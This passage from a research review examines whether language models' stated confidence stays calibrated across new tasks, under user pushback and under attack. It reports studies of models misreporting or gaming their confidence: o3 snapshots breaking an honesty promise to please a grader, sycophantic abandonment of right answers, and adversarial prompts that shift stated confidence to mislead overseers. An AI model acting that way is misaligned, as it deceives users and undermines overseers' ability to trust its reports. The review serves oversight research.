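Here the gain in calibration carried over better than the gain in discrimination. RLCR cut ECE by 0.20 on mathematics and 0.16 on the general sets, but raised AUROC by 0.10 on mathematics and only 0.04 on the general sets. That seems to contradict Damani and colleagues' results, but this model got only about 45% right on the general sets, so lowering every confidence figure would have reduced ECE there. CalibSFT alone cut ECE on the general sets by almost half, even though its AUROC was worse than the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues' untrained model also had less room to improve, since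 its confidence figures already separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

Across the mathematics sets, the correlation between the model's average confidence and its accuracy was 0.77 after RLCR, and 0.96 when CalibSFT came first. Across the general sets, the correlations were lower, at 0.51 and 0.73. Even the better model's confidence would therefore give an overseer only a rough idea of how accurate it was on a new subject.

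Wu and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that calibration is a skill a model can learn separately from facts. Training their small model only on mathematics made it much better calibrated on SimpleQA, where it rivaled far larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when Damani and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained model the same questions, its ECE was still 0.54 and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Whether calibration extends to unfamiliar tasks seems to depend on the model and the details of its training.

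*CALIBER* (2026) tests a method in which a model states its confidence before and after reasoning. Two models trained this way on mathematics, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, had lower expected calibration error on GPQA and TriviaQA than models trained with the rival methods. *CALIBER* still describes calibration on new kinds of question as challenging.

Calibration can also fail to carry over when the model changes. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that a rescaling formula learned on one model can make another's calibration much worse. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) had better results with a separately trained companion that gives confidence scores for a model's answers. The companion's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 on versions of the model from other stages of training. With models trained by RLCR, it helped at an early stage but less consistently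 later. An overseer would therefore need to recheck calibration after a model update, even if the tasks stayed the same.

### Training on critiques

Zong and colleagues tested whether CritiCal, which trains a model on critiques of its confidence, carries over from general knowledge to mathematics. They trained two models on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and tested them on MATH-Perturb, a set of altered mathematics problems.

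| Tested on MATH-Perturb | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Untrained | 37.8% | 0.609 | 0.571 |
| Critiques, general knowledge | 42.2% | 0.571 | 0.593 |
| Critiques, mathematics | 40.0% | 0.588 | 0.593 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | |
| Untrained | 65.1% | 0.480 | 0.274 |
| Critiques, general knowledge | 69.1% | 0.434 | 0.350 |
| Critiques, mathematics | 69.1% | 0.432 | 0.328 |

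Critiques of general-knowledge answers helped about as much as critiques of mathematics answers. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that the method generalizes well. Training on target confidence figures without critiques gave little or no improvement on the new problems.

However, the critiques may not have taught Qwen anything about confidence that it could use in mathematics. Its ECE fell by 3.8 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 4.3. If all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99% both before and after training. Its AUROC rose by only 0.02, which could easily be noise if the test had about 230 problems, as the percentages suggest. DeepSeek's AUROC rose more but was still worse than chance.

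### Changes in wording

Rewording a prompt can also create unfamiliar conditions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions, using ten instructions with the same meaning, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they compared each model's confidence across the instructions that had produced the same answer.

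The models' stated confidence hardly changed across instructions. Its standard deviation averaged about one percentage point on science questions and two on PopQA, a set of factual questions on which the models were badly overconfident.

Verbalized confidence also hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues had each model answer the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. They then compared the confidence gap between the most and least common answers with the ordinary variation in confidence among answers in the most common group. For verbalized confidence, the gap and the variation differed by about 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA. For the probabilities that the models assigned to the words of their answers, they differed by 17 and 20 points.

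A model may therefore seem steady because its confidence depends mostly on the question. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a forecaster that knew how hard each question was but ignored the answers still scored well, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a forecaster would help an overseer choose which questions to check, but it would work on new tasks only if it could tell which of the new questions were hard. An objection to a particular answer would not change its confidence.

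Other changes in wording have larger effects. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, presenting an answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised confidence by up to 19.5% on school mathematics and 19.6% on open-ended questions. Xia and colleagues varied only the instruction to answer, and only in English. Their results don't show how much it matters whether a prompt asks for "doubts", "objections" or "bugs", or what happens in other languages or during long agent tasks.

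### Using one prompt on many tasks

If a prompt's wording can affect the results, then when researchers try several prompts and report the best one, its result may be due to luck. A stricter test would be to fix the wording in advance and then use it on new kinds of tasks.

Zong and colleagues tested a fairly similar method, self-critique, over repeated rounds on six sets of questions with four models. On average, ECE and AUROC both worsened on the factual questions and improved slightly on mathematics. However, the models were asked for a general review rather than for objections.

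Damani and colleagues' analysis prompt is closer to a request for counterarguments. They also tested it on the six new sets, including with the ordinarily trained model, whose training had not covered this kind of analysis.

| | HotpotQA, ECE | Six new sets, ECE | Six new sets, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
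| RLCR, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The prompt reduced calibration error more on the new sets than on HotpotQA. However, the model's average confidence on the new sets had been almost 100% and apparently fell only to about 92%. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer could explain most of that improvement. Damani and colleagues don't report AUROC for this comparison or separate results for each set, so we can't tell whether the model lost more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, or whether calibration got worse on the easy questions.

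Neither group registered its prompt wording in advance, and Kaddour and colleagues tested their bug-hunting prompt on only one set of programming tasks. Jhang did register tests in advance, but those tests asked for several estimates rather than counterarguments. So none of these studies shows that a counterargument prompt with wording fixed in advance improves discrimination on unfamiliar tasks. A proper test would also include some easy questions, where lower confidence can make calibration worse.

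## Does the calibration hold under pressure from users and attackers?

A model's confidence can also become miscalibrated on a familiar task when a user insists that a right answer is wrong, or when an attacker plants text meant to change the confidence the model states. The model should sometimes give way to a user's objection because it can contain real information, but an attacker's text is not evidence about whether the answer is right.

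### When a user disagrees

How far an objection should lower confidence depends on how often the person objecting is right. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should lower its confidence by 17 points and keep its answer. If the adviser is right only half the time, the model should not lower its confidence at all.

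*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this standard. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities, then read advice attributed to a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The researchers either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or blanked it out, and calculated Gemma's confidence from its word probabilities. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal.

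| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 21 points too high |
| Agrees | 5 points too high | 9 points too high |
| Disagrees | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In the example above, that would lower its confidence from 80% to 37%. It changed its answer 85% of the time, compared with 39% when its first answer was visible. Even when the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma changed about half of the hidden answers it had given with 77% confidence.

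In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its earlier answer. Under that condition, Gemma's confidence after an objection was only 9 points too high, partly because it gave too much weight to both its own answer and the objection, and these errors offset each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o also showed both biases.

These figures combine right and wrong first answers, so they don't show whether the changes helped. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports the two separately for models that were asked "Are you sure?" One model corrected seven wrong answers and lost two right ones. Another corrected six and lost 72, so its total fell from 133 right answers to 67.

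A model's response to one kind of challenge does not predict its response to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models. They ranked the models by how often each gave way when a user asserted the opposite answer, and again by how often each gave way when a user merely questioned it. The two rankings bore almost no resemblance to each other. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any work.

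### Naming an answer

The most important factor seems to be whether the user names another answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different replies from the user.

| User's reply | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
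| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | −10 points |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 | −10 points |
| Objects, names no other answer | 12 | 71 | −16 points |
| Objects, names the right answer | 65 | 15 | −15 points |
| Objects, names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −17 points |
| Names a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 | −14 points |

(Most of the 15 losses after a correct objection are scoring errors, because the first answer was already a version of the right one.)

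Stated confidence fell by almost the same amount after true and false objections, and it fell by 10 points even when the user agreed. On average, an overseer could not use the drop to judge whether an objection was valid. The pattern varied by model, and Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after all four main replies.

A request for counterarguments is a bit like an objection that names no other answer, because both suggest that something may be wrong without giving a correct answer. In Tran's test, that kind of objection made six right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected. This is a good reason to have the model commit to an answer first and use its counterarguments only to set its confidence.

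After the model had repeated its answers once, Tran also sent a message letting it reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right. An abstention was therefore some evidence that an answer was wrong, but if an overseer checked every abstention, nearly half of the answers checked would be right.

Some models distinguish true corrections from false ones. On 200 trivia questions, Phi-4 fixed 50 wrong answers when the user named the right one and gave up eight correct answers when the user named a wrong one. Llama-3-8B fixed 48 and gave up 56. The two models accepted true corrections about equally often, so Phi-4's resistance to false ones wasn't a general reluctance to change its answers.

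Tran's users gave no reasons, whereas *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested reasons with as little social pressure as possible. The researchers had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. With extended reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its correct answers, and the other six models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments worked no better, on average, than one-sentence arguments. Models switched to wrong answers most often on questions about moral disputes (81%) and least often in elementary mathematics (21%), where a model can check the working.

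The models that best resisted wrong arguments also wrote the most persuasive ones. GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B each wrote arguments that made other models abandon correct answers at least 57% of the time. This is a problem for judging an answer by the strength of the objections to it, because a capable model can write a convincing objection to a correct answer.

### Confidence after a challenge

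A model that gives in to pressure may sound quite sure of its new answer. In tests reported by *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that abandoned a right answer had originally given it a probability of 0.90 and had given the wrong alternative 0.06. Pressure raised the probability of the wrong alternative by 0.79. Simple confidence filters couldn't reliably separate these harmful changes from helpful ones.

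In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured calibration before and after a persuasive challenge, using three small open models and three sets of questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence rose after the challenge in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The researchers also trained two small probes to predict correctness from each model's internal activity. One learned from pooled answers from before and after challenges, and the other had a separate target for each stage of the conversation. The table gives averages across the nine combinations.

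| Source of confidence | ECE before a challenge | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probe, stages pooled | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Probe, separate targets | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Good calibration across a whole set of conversations can hide poor calibration after pushback, but training for each stage can correct this. With separate targets for each stage, the probe may have learned little more than how often an answer survives this kind of challenge, so its calibration could fail with users whose objections are usually right. An overseer who sees only text also couldn't use the probe.

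Tran got a different result for stated confidence with one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B, also on trivia. After false objections, ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Average confidence fell from 28% to 10% while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%, so the model remained about as underconfident as before. More encouragingly, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Counterarguments are supposed to produce this kind of gain, but this is only one small model.

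How confidence was measured also mattered. The AUROC of the model's word probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.63 after the false objections. Tran also asked the model whether its latest answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". The AUROC of this second measure stayed at about 0.86. When the model had replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, the probability of "true" fell by 85 points on average, so the model was apparently repeating an answer that it would reject if asked directly.

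Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, for a reasoning model's confidence under repeated pressure. It suggests that writing out the reasoning makes the model highly confident. The same may have happened to the debating models, whose confidence rose with each speech.

Training that rewards agreement might worsen a model's calibration, though the evidence is weak. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for accepting planted wrong answers tended to harm its calibration, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

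### Text written to change confidence

Inserted text can make a model drop correct answers even when it doesn't come from an attacker, who can choose text for its effect. When Tran inserted a sentence from a source document that didn't contain the answer, some models dropped up to 70% of their correct answers.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks designed to lower a model's stated confidence. One of the most effective attacks lowered confidence on 43% of prompts, by an average of 18 points on those prompts, and changed 42% of the answers that had been right. In the worst case, a model's average confidence fell by about 30 points. GPT-4o was less affected. Two attacks lowered its average confidence by 5 and 7 points and changed 13% and 25% of its right answers. These results may not hold for newer models.

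Attacks lowered confidence most where it was already low. On one set of questions, a prompt that had Llama-3-8B rate each step of its reasoning gave an average confidence of 61%, which one attack cut by 9 points. A plain prompt gave 87%, and the same attack cut it by just over one point. If counterarguments lower a model's confidence, they could also make it easier for an attack to lower it further. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test that, and the step-by-step ratings may have been easier to attack for some other reason.

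When the researchers removed more words from a question, the models changed their answers more often, but their average stated confidence moved by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone. Confidence changed a great deal when a prompt explicitly told the model to be more or less confident. This fits the objection that a request for counterarguments works as a hint about how confident to be, since the models responded more to instructions about confidence than to losing the information they needed.

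Defenses did little against the attacks. Two methods that altered incoming prompts also changed the model's confidence on unattacked prompts, and filters usually missed most attacks.

In the earlier example, the overseer finds all 40 errors among 100 answers with 40 checks, because right answers have 80% confidence and wrong ones 30%. If an attacker lowers the confidence of 20 right answers to 10%, the overseer checks those first and finds only 20 errors. The overseer also finds only 20 if the attacker instead raises the confidence of 20 wrong answers to 90%, because the checks run out before reaching them.

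If the overseer accepts every answer above a confidence cutoff, such as 70%, and has time to check the rest, attacks that lower confidence waste checks, while attacks that raise it let errors through. Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower confidence. But *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) shows that an attacker with full access to a model that reads images and text can reverse the meaning of the model's internal confidence signal without changing its answer.

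### Resisting or giving way

A model that practices finding fault with its own answers could become harder to mislead, because it might already have considered a user's objection and found it weak. But it might instead learn to back down whenever a user objects, whatever the objection is.

Some evidence points to the second danger. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models the same wrong arguments with an added note saying the model had written them in an earlier session. All seven models gave up more right answers, by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose from 23% to 30% for GPT-5.1 and from 64% to 83% for Qwen3.5-4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models put more trust in answers presented as their own, and the same seems to be true of objections. A counterargument prompt fills the conversation with objections that the model did write.

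Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist persuasion toward wrong answers and to accept persuasion toward right ones. They had two models discuss trivia questions, generated several possible replies at each point, and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from cases where they should have resisted persuasion, some only from cases where they should have accepted it, and some from an equal mix. Half the test conversations pushed a model from a right answer to a wrong one, and half did the reverse.

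| Llama-3.1-70B | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained to give way | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist pressure left it unable to accept corrections. This training helped two smaller models keep their right answers, but it didn't help this one, partly because some versions of it refused to answer at all. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept corrections improved both skills. On a separate set of questions, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% after the user questioned its answers, while the accuracy of the model trained on both skills stayed at 73%.

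A smaller model trained on both seemed to decide by comparing how probable it found the two answers. Those probabilities alone correctly predicted whether it would switch in 96% of cases. How confident the other speaker sounded had no clear effect. So resisting bad objections and accepting good ones aren't inherently in conflict, provided the model has some idea which answer is more plausible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that models are most suggestible where they know least, which suggests that this will often fail on unfamiliar subjects.

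The effect of practicing counterarguments may therefore depend on what usually follows them in training. The practice resembles training to give way if the model mostly backs down after raising objections, and training to resist if it mostly dismisses them. Damani and colleagues' RLCR rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, so weighing its objections can increase a model's reward. But the model writes these objections itself while its answer stays fixed, so a user who proposes a different answer would be a new situation.

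A model that weighs objections well still needs to know something about who is objecting, because the same objection should change its confidence more when it comes from an expert than when it comes from someone who objects to everything. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tested a correction that accounts for the user's suggestion and confidence. The correction generally improved confidence estimates when users were calibrated, but the results were less conclusive when they weren't.

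### What a fair test needs

A test has to challenge both right and wrong first answers, because the number of changed answers doesn't measure whether accuracy rose or fell. If 60 of 100 first answers are right, a model that changes 40 could end up with 100 right or only 20. The test also has to record changes of answer separately from changes in confidence.

| First answer | User's reply | Best answer afterward | Best confidence in the first answer |
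|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Argues for a wrong answer | Unchanged | Stays high |
| Wrong | Argues for the right answer | The right answer | Falls sharply |
| Wrong | Argues for another wrong answer | Not the user's answer | Stays low or falls |
| Either | Asks for the answer again | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row is a control in which users merely asked again, and Tran still saw a 10-point fall. Without this control, that fall would look like a response to criticism. Huang and Zhang used a similar control, replaying each conversation with the challenge deleted.

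True and false arguments should also be equally persuasive. A true argument is often easier to make well, so a model could score highly just by following the better-written one. People who don't know the answers could rate the arguments, and the researchers could then pair true and false ones with similar ratings, lengths and tones. The model under test shouldn't do the rating, because if the arguments were equally persuasive to that model, it by definition couldn't tell them apart.

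After challenging a model's answer, researchers should record its confidence in both that answer and its final one. If the model moves from 80% confidence in one answer to 80% in a rival, the confidence figure stays the same, although confidence in the first answer has fallen to 20% or less. Comparing AUROC before and after the challenge would show whether an overseer could still use the model's confidence to pick out errors.

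Researchers should then test the same model with an ordinary prompt, with a counterargument prompt, and after calibration training. As a control, another version should write the same amount of text without objections.

No study seems to have tested how counterargument prompts or calibration training affect a model's stated confidence when users argue for both true and false claims. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues balanced true and false persuasion but scored only the models' answers. Tran matched the wording of true and false objections and measured confidence, but the users gave no arguments and the models had no special prompt or training. Zhang and colleagues trained for calibration under pressure, but they didn't balance true and false objections, and they probed the model's internal activity instead of measuring the confidence it stated.

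## Does stated doubt match the model's own estimate?

Tran talked a small model out of its right answers. The model repeated the user's wrong answers but apparently would have rejected them if asked directly whether they were true. A model's stated confidence could likewise differ from its own estimate. Stated doubt is honest only if it matches that estimate, so testing its honesty requires a way to find the estimate without relying on what the model writes.

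### Looking for an estimate inside the model

A language model turns each token it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations on many questions, note which questions the model gets right, and fit a probe, which predicts success from a weighted sum of the activations. They keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

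In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations recorded before the model started answering. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

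A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked how likely it was to solve the question. It also worked well, but used a direction in the activations almost unrelated to the first probe's. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that models fail to use the information in their activations about their own accuracy.

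This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because two probes at right angles can still make similar predictions if the activations they measure rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar partly addressed this by comparing sets of ten directions and finding them about as far apart as random sets.

To show which information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its stated confidence changes. Probes alone can't show this. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Google's Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. The model read a trivia question, its own answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. Because models read from left to right, the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

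When the researchers inserted those activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't have this effect. So Gemma had already formed something like a confidence estimate before anyone asked for it. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on word probabilities together explained 10%.

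If a model reports its confidence by retrieving an estimate it stored right after answering, counterarguments it writes later may have little effect on the confidence it reports. But the main experiments did not include written reasoning. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues found that the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

A model may not have a single estimate to report. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three measures of internal confidence to the same reasoning and got different results for how faithfully the models' wording reflected that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current models when internal confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers. A score of 1 means the wording matches internal confidence perfectly, and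 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

Prompts can help somewhat. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that asking models to express uncertainty raised their scores on this scale by up to 0.2, and that no single wording worked best for every model. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that prompts meant to improve faithfulness didn't carry over to reasoning models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), telling models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

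### Steering stated confidence towards the probe

Miao and Ungar also tried to close the gap by changing the model's activations. They asked the model for its confidence on the same questions using 11 prompts that called for confidence levels from very low to very high. Then they subtracted the average activations for low confidence ratings from the average for high ones. Adding the resulting "steering vector" to the activations raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowers it.

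For each new question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success. A curve fitted on other questions then gave how much steering should make the model state that figure. The table shows the results on competition mathematics, including the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate on each question.

| | ECE, unsteered → steered | Average distance, unsteered → steered |
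|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 20 → 11 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 40 → 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 37 → 12 points |

These gains are large, and they reflect more than a uniform shift because each question gets its own adjustment. But the improvement comes from the probe, and anyone with access to the activations could read the probe's estimate without steering the model. Steering does show that the researchers found a direction that controls stated confidence.

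The probe also makes its estimate before the model answers, so the estimate applies to the question rather than to any particular answer. If a model solves a problem half the time, its right and wrong attempts get the same 50% estimate. An overseer would learn that the problem is hard for the model, but not whether the answer in front of them is wrong.

Miao and Ungar asked for confidence in a separate run, without asking for a solution, because asking for both together seemed to do harm. In the separate run, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When one prompt asked for both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but written reasoning can't have caused the change, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything.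 The result therefore doesn't show that making a model argue before rating itself does harm.

A cruder intervention applies the same adjustment to every answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small group of components that raise stated confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. At the best settings, steering those components cut ECE on factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. They measured ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so much of the improvement could come from a uniform shift in confidence.

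### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

A model's confidence should depend on which answer it gives. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this by collecting up to 30 answers to the same question and comparing the probabilities a model gave to each possible confidence rating after each answer. For most pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly identical. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the models still gave mostly high ratings.

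Their training method, also called ADVICE, uses pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. It rewards the model for rating the right answer higher and for making the two ratings add up to about 100%. The method needed only one or two thousand trivia questions. The table shows AUROC before and after training, on trivia and on two kinds of question that weren't in the training data.

| AUROC, before → after | TriviaQA (trivia) | MMLU (academic subjects) | LogiQA (logic) |
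|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.58 |

ECE also fell in all nine comparisons. After training, the models' confidence dropped sharply when padding replaced the answer, which suggests that they had learned to take the answer into account. Prompting the untrained models to consider their answer raised AUROC by at most 0.035. That prompt didn't ask for objections, but its small effect is a reason not to expect much from adding a line to a prompt.

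Seo and colleagues argue that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. Their results fit that, but a rival method that trains the model on a version of the Brier score had a higher AUROC for Gemma on all three sets of questions. That method may also have taught the model to use the answer, or it may have worked in some other way. The padding test doesn't show which, because it compared only ADVICE and the untrained models.

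The finding also seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that Gemma 3 draws its confidence from the answer. When they blocked the line break's access to the answer, about a fifth of the ratings changed. Differences between the models may explain the conflict. Gemma 3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia before any special training, while that of Seo and colleagues' untrained models was close to chance.

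A counterargument might help a model that ignores its answer by forcing it to look at the answer again. But the model might ignore the counterargument too.

### Does the objection cause the lower number?

Suppose a model writes a strong objection to an answer and then states 40% confidence in that answer. The objection may have lowered its confidence. Or the model may already have doubted the answer, and that doubt may have led to both the objection and the number. The request for objections may also have lowered the number regardless of what the model wrote. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) acknowledges a similar difficulty with its own confidence ratings, which models gave right after their reasoning and may have generated together with it.

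Researchers can separate these explanations by editing the objection, leaving the request in the prompt, and asking the model for its confidence again. They could delete the objection, replace it with one from another question, or weaken it by changing a specific flaw to a vague worry.

| Edit | If the content lowers confidence | If any doubtful-sounding text lowers it | If the request alone lowers it |
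|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the objection | Rises | Rises | Stays low |
| Swap in one from another question | Rises | Stays low | Stays low |
| Weaken it | Rises | Stays low | Stays low |

If an objection's content matters, confidence should also rise most where the original objection was strongest. The results in the third column could also come from a model that was already going to report a low number before it wrote the objection. Running the model again without asking for an objection would distinguish these two explanations.

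No one seems to have run the swap or weakening test on requested counterarguments, but researchers have tried deletion tests on ordinary reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) took reasoning written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, removed one component at a time, and had the model answer and rate its confidence again. The table gives results for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA first and NonambigQA second.

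| Removed from the reasoning | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 / 0.195 | 0.782 / 0.749 |
| Discussion of its own confidence | 0.063 / 0.187 | 0.763 / 0.718 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 / 0.262 | 0.837 / 0.784 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.341 | 0.734 / 0.728 |
| All reasoning | 0.150 / 0.359 | 0.689 / 0.618 |

Without the hedges, the model became more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hedges apparently lowered its confidence scores without helping it tell which answers to doubt. The hint objection predicts the same effect from counterarguments.

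Removing the alternatives hurt calibration most and also lowered AUROC. It left only the reasoning that supported the final answer, much like the one-sided evidence that Koriat and colleagues blamed for overconfidence in people. So the alternatives did affect the model's stated confidence. However, Yoon and colleagues didn't compare this with deleting the same amount of other text, and the model produced the alternatives while looking for an answer, not in response to a request for objections. The model's discussion of its own confidence is closer to a requested self-critique, and removing it made little difference.

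Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was better calibrated with its written analysis than without it, but that doesn't show that the content of the analysis mattered. In another experiment, they had the model write several separate analyses of the same answer. The model usually stated about the same confidence after each one, and averaging these figures improved the Brier score only modestly. Either the model raised much the same doubts each time, or its stated confidence didn't depend much on the analysis.

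A model's confidence in the same text can also vary with the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models gave identical partial solutions lower confidence, on average, under the standard prompt than when the prompt contained additional context. An overseer therefore can't assume that a given objection will always change a model's confidence by the same amount.

Written reasoning may be least informative when a model is unsure. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that models' answers departed further from what their written steps supported when the models were less certain of the answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. If the same is true of objections, they would explain the stated confidence worst on the answers an overseer most needs to check.

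### Rewarding the appearance of doubt

A mismatch between a model's stated doubt and its own estimate could simply be a reporting error, but training could also reward misreporting. If graders prefer answers that seem careful, a model could score higher by listing objections that don't weaken its answer, or by stating 60% when its own estimate is 90%.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models act on beliefs about what graders reward. This is hard to see in ordinary behavior, because graders and users usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other's, the preferences were swapped. If each copy tends to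 write in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is seeking reward.

In early trials, models inferred that if one authority liked something, the others would too. A model told only what the grader liked would therefore have followed the grader's taste even if it was trying to please users, so its behavior wouldn't have shown which of them it was trying to please.

The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete a task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. When those preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model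 became more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training.

This is only indirect evidence about confidence reports, because Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and didn't measure stated confidence or counterarguments. They limit their claims to the situations they tested, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that a released model would have. But the promise test shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes a grader rewards, and slightly misstating confidence is easier than breaking a promise.

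The same method could test for feigned doubt. Researchers would train one copy of a model on text saying that graders reward caution while users want plain estimates, and another copy on text saying the reverse. Both would then answer questions with known answers. If the copies differed in stated confidence but not in accuracy or probe estimates, at least one would be misreporting. The researchers would have to refit the probes for each copy, since the extra training could change the activations.

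Such a test might well find models hiding doubt rather than feigning it. Fein and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to hedged ones, so training on those scores would reward a model for hiding its doubts.

### Where a scoring rule removes the incentive

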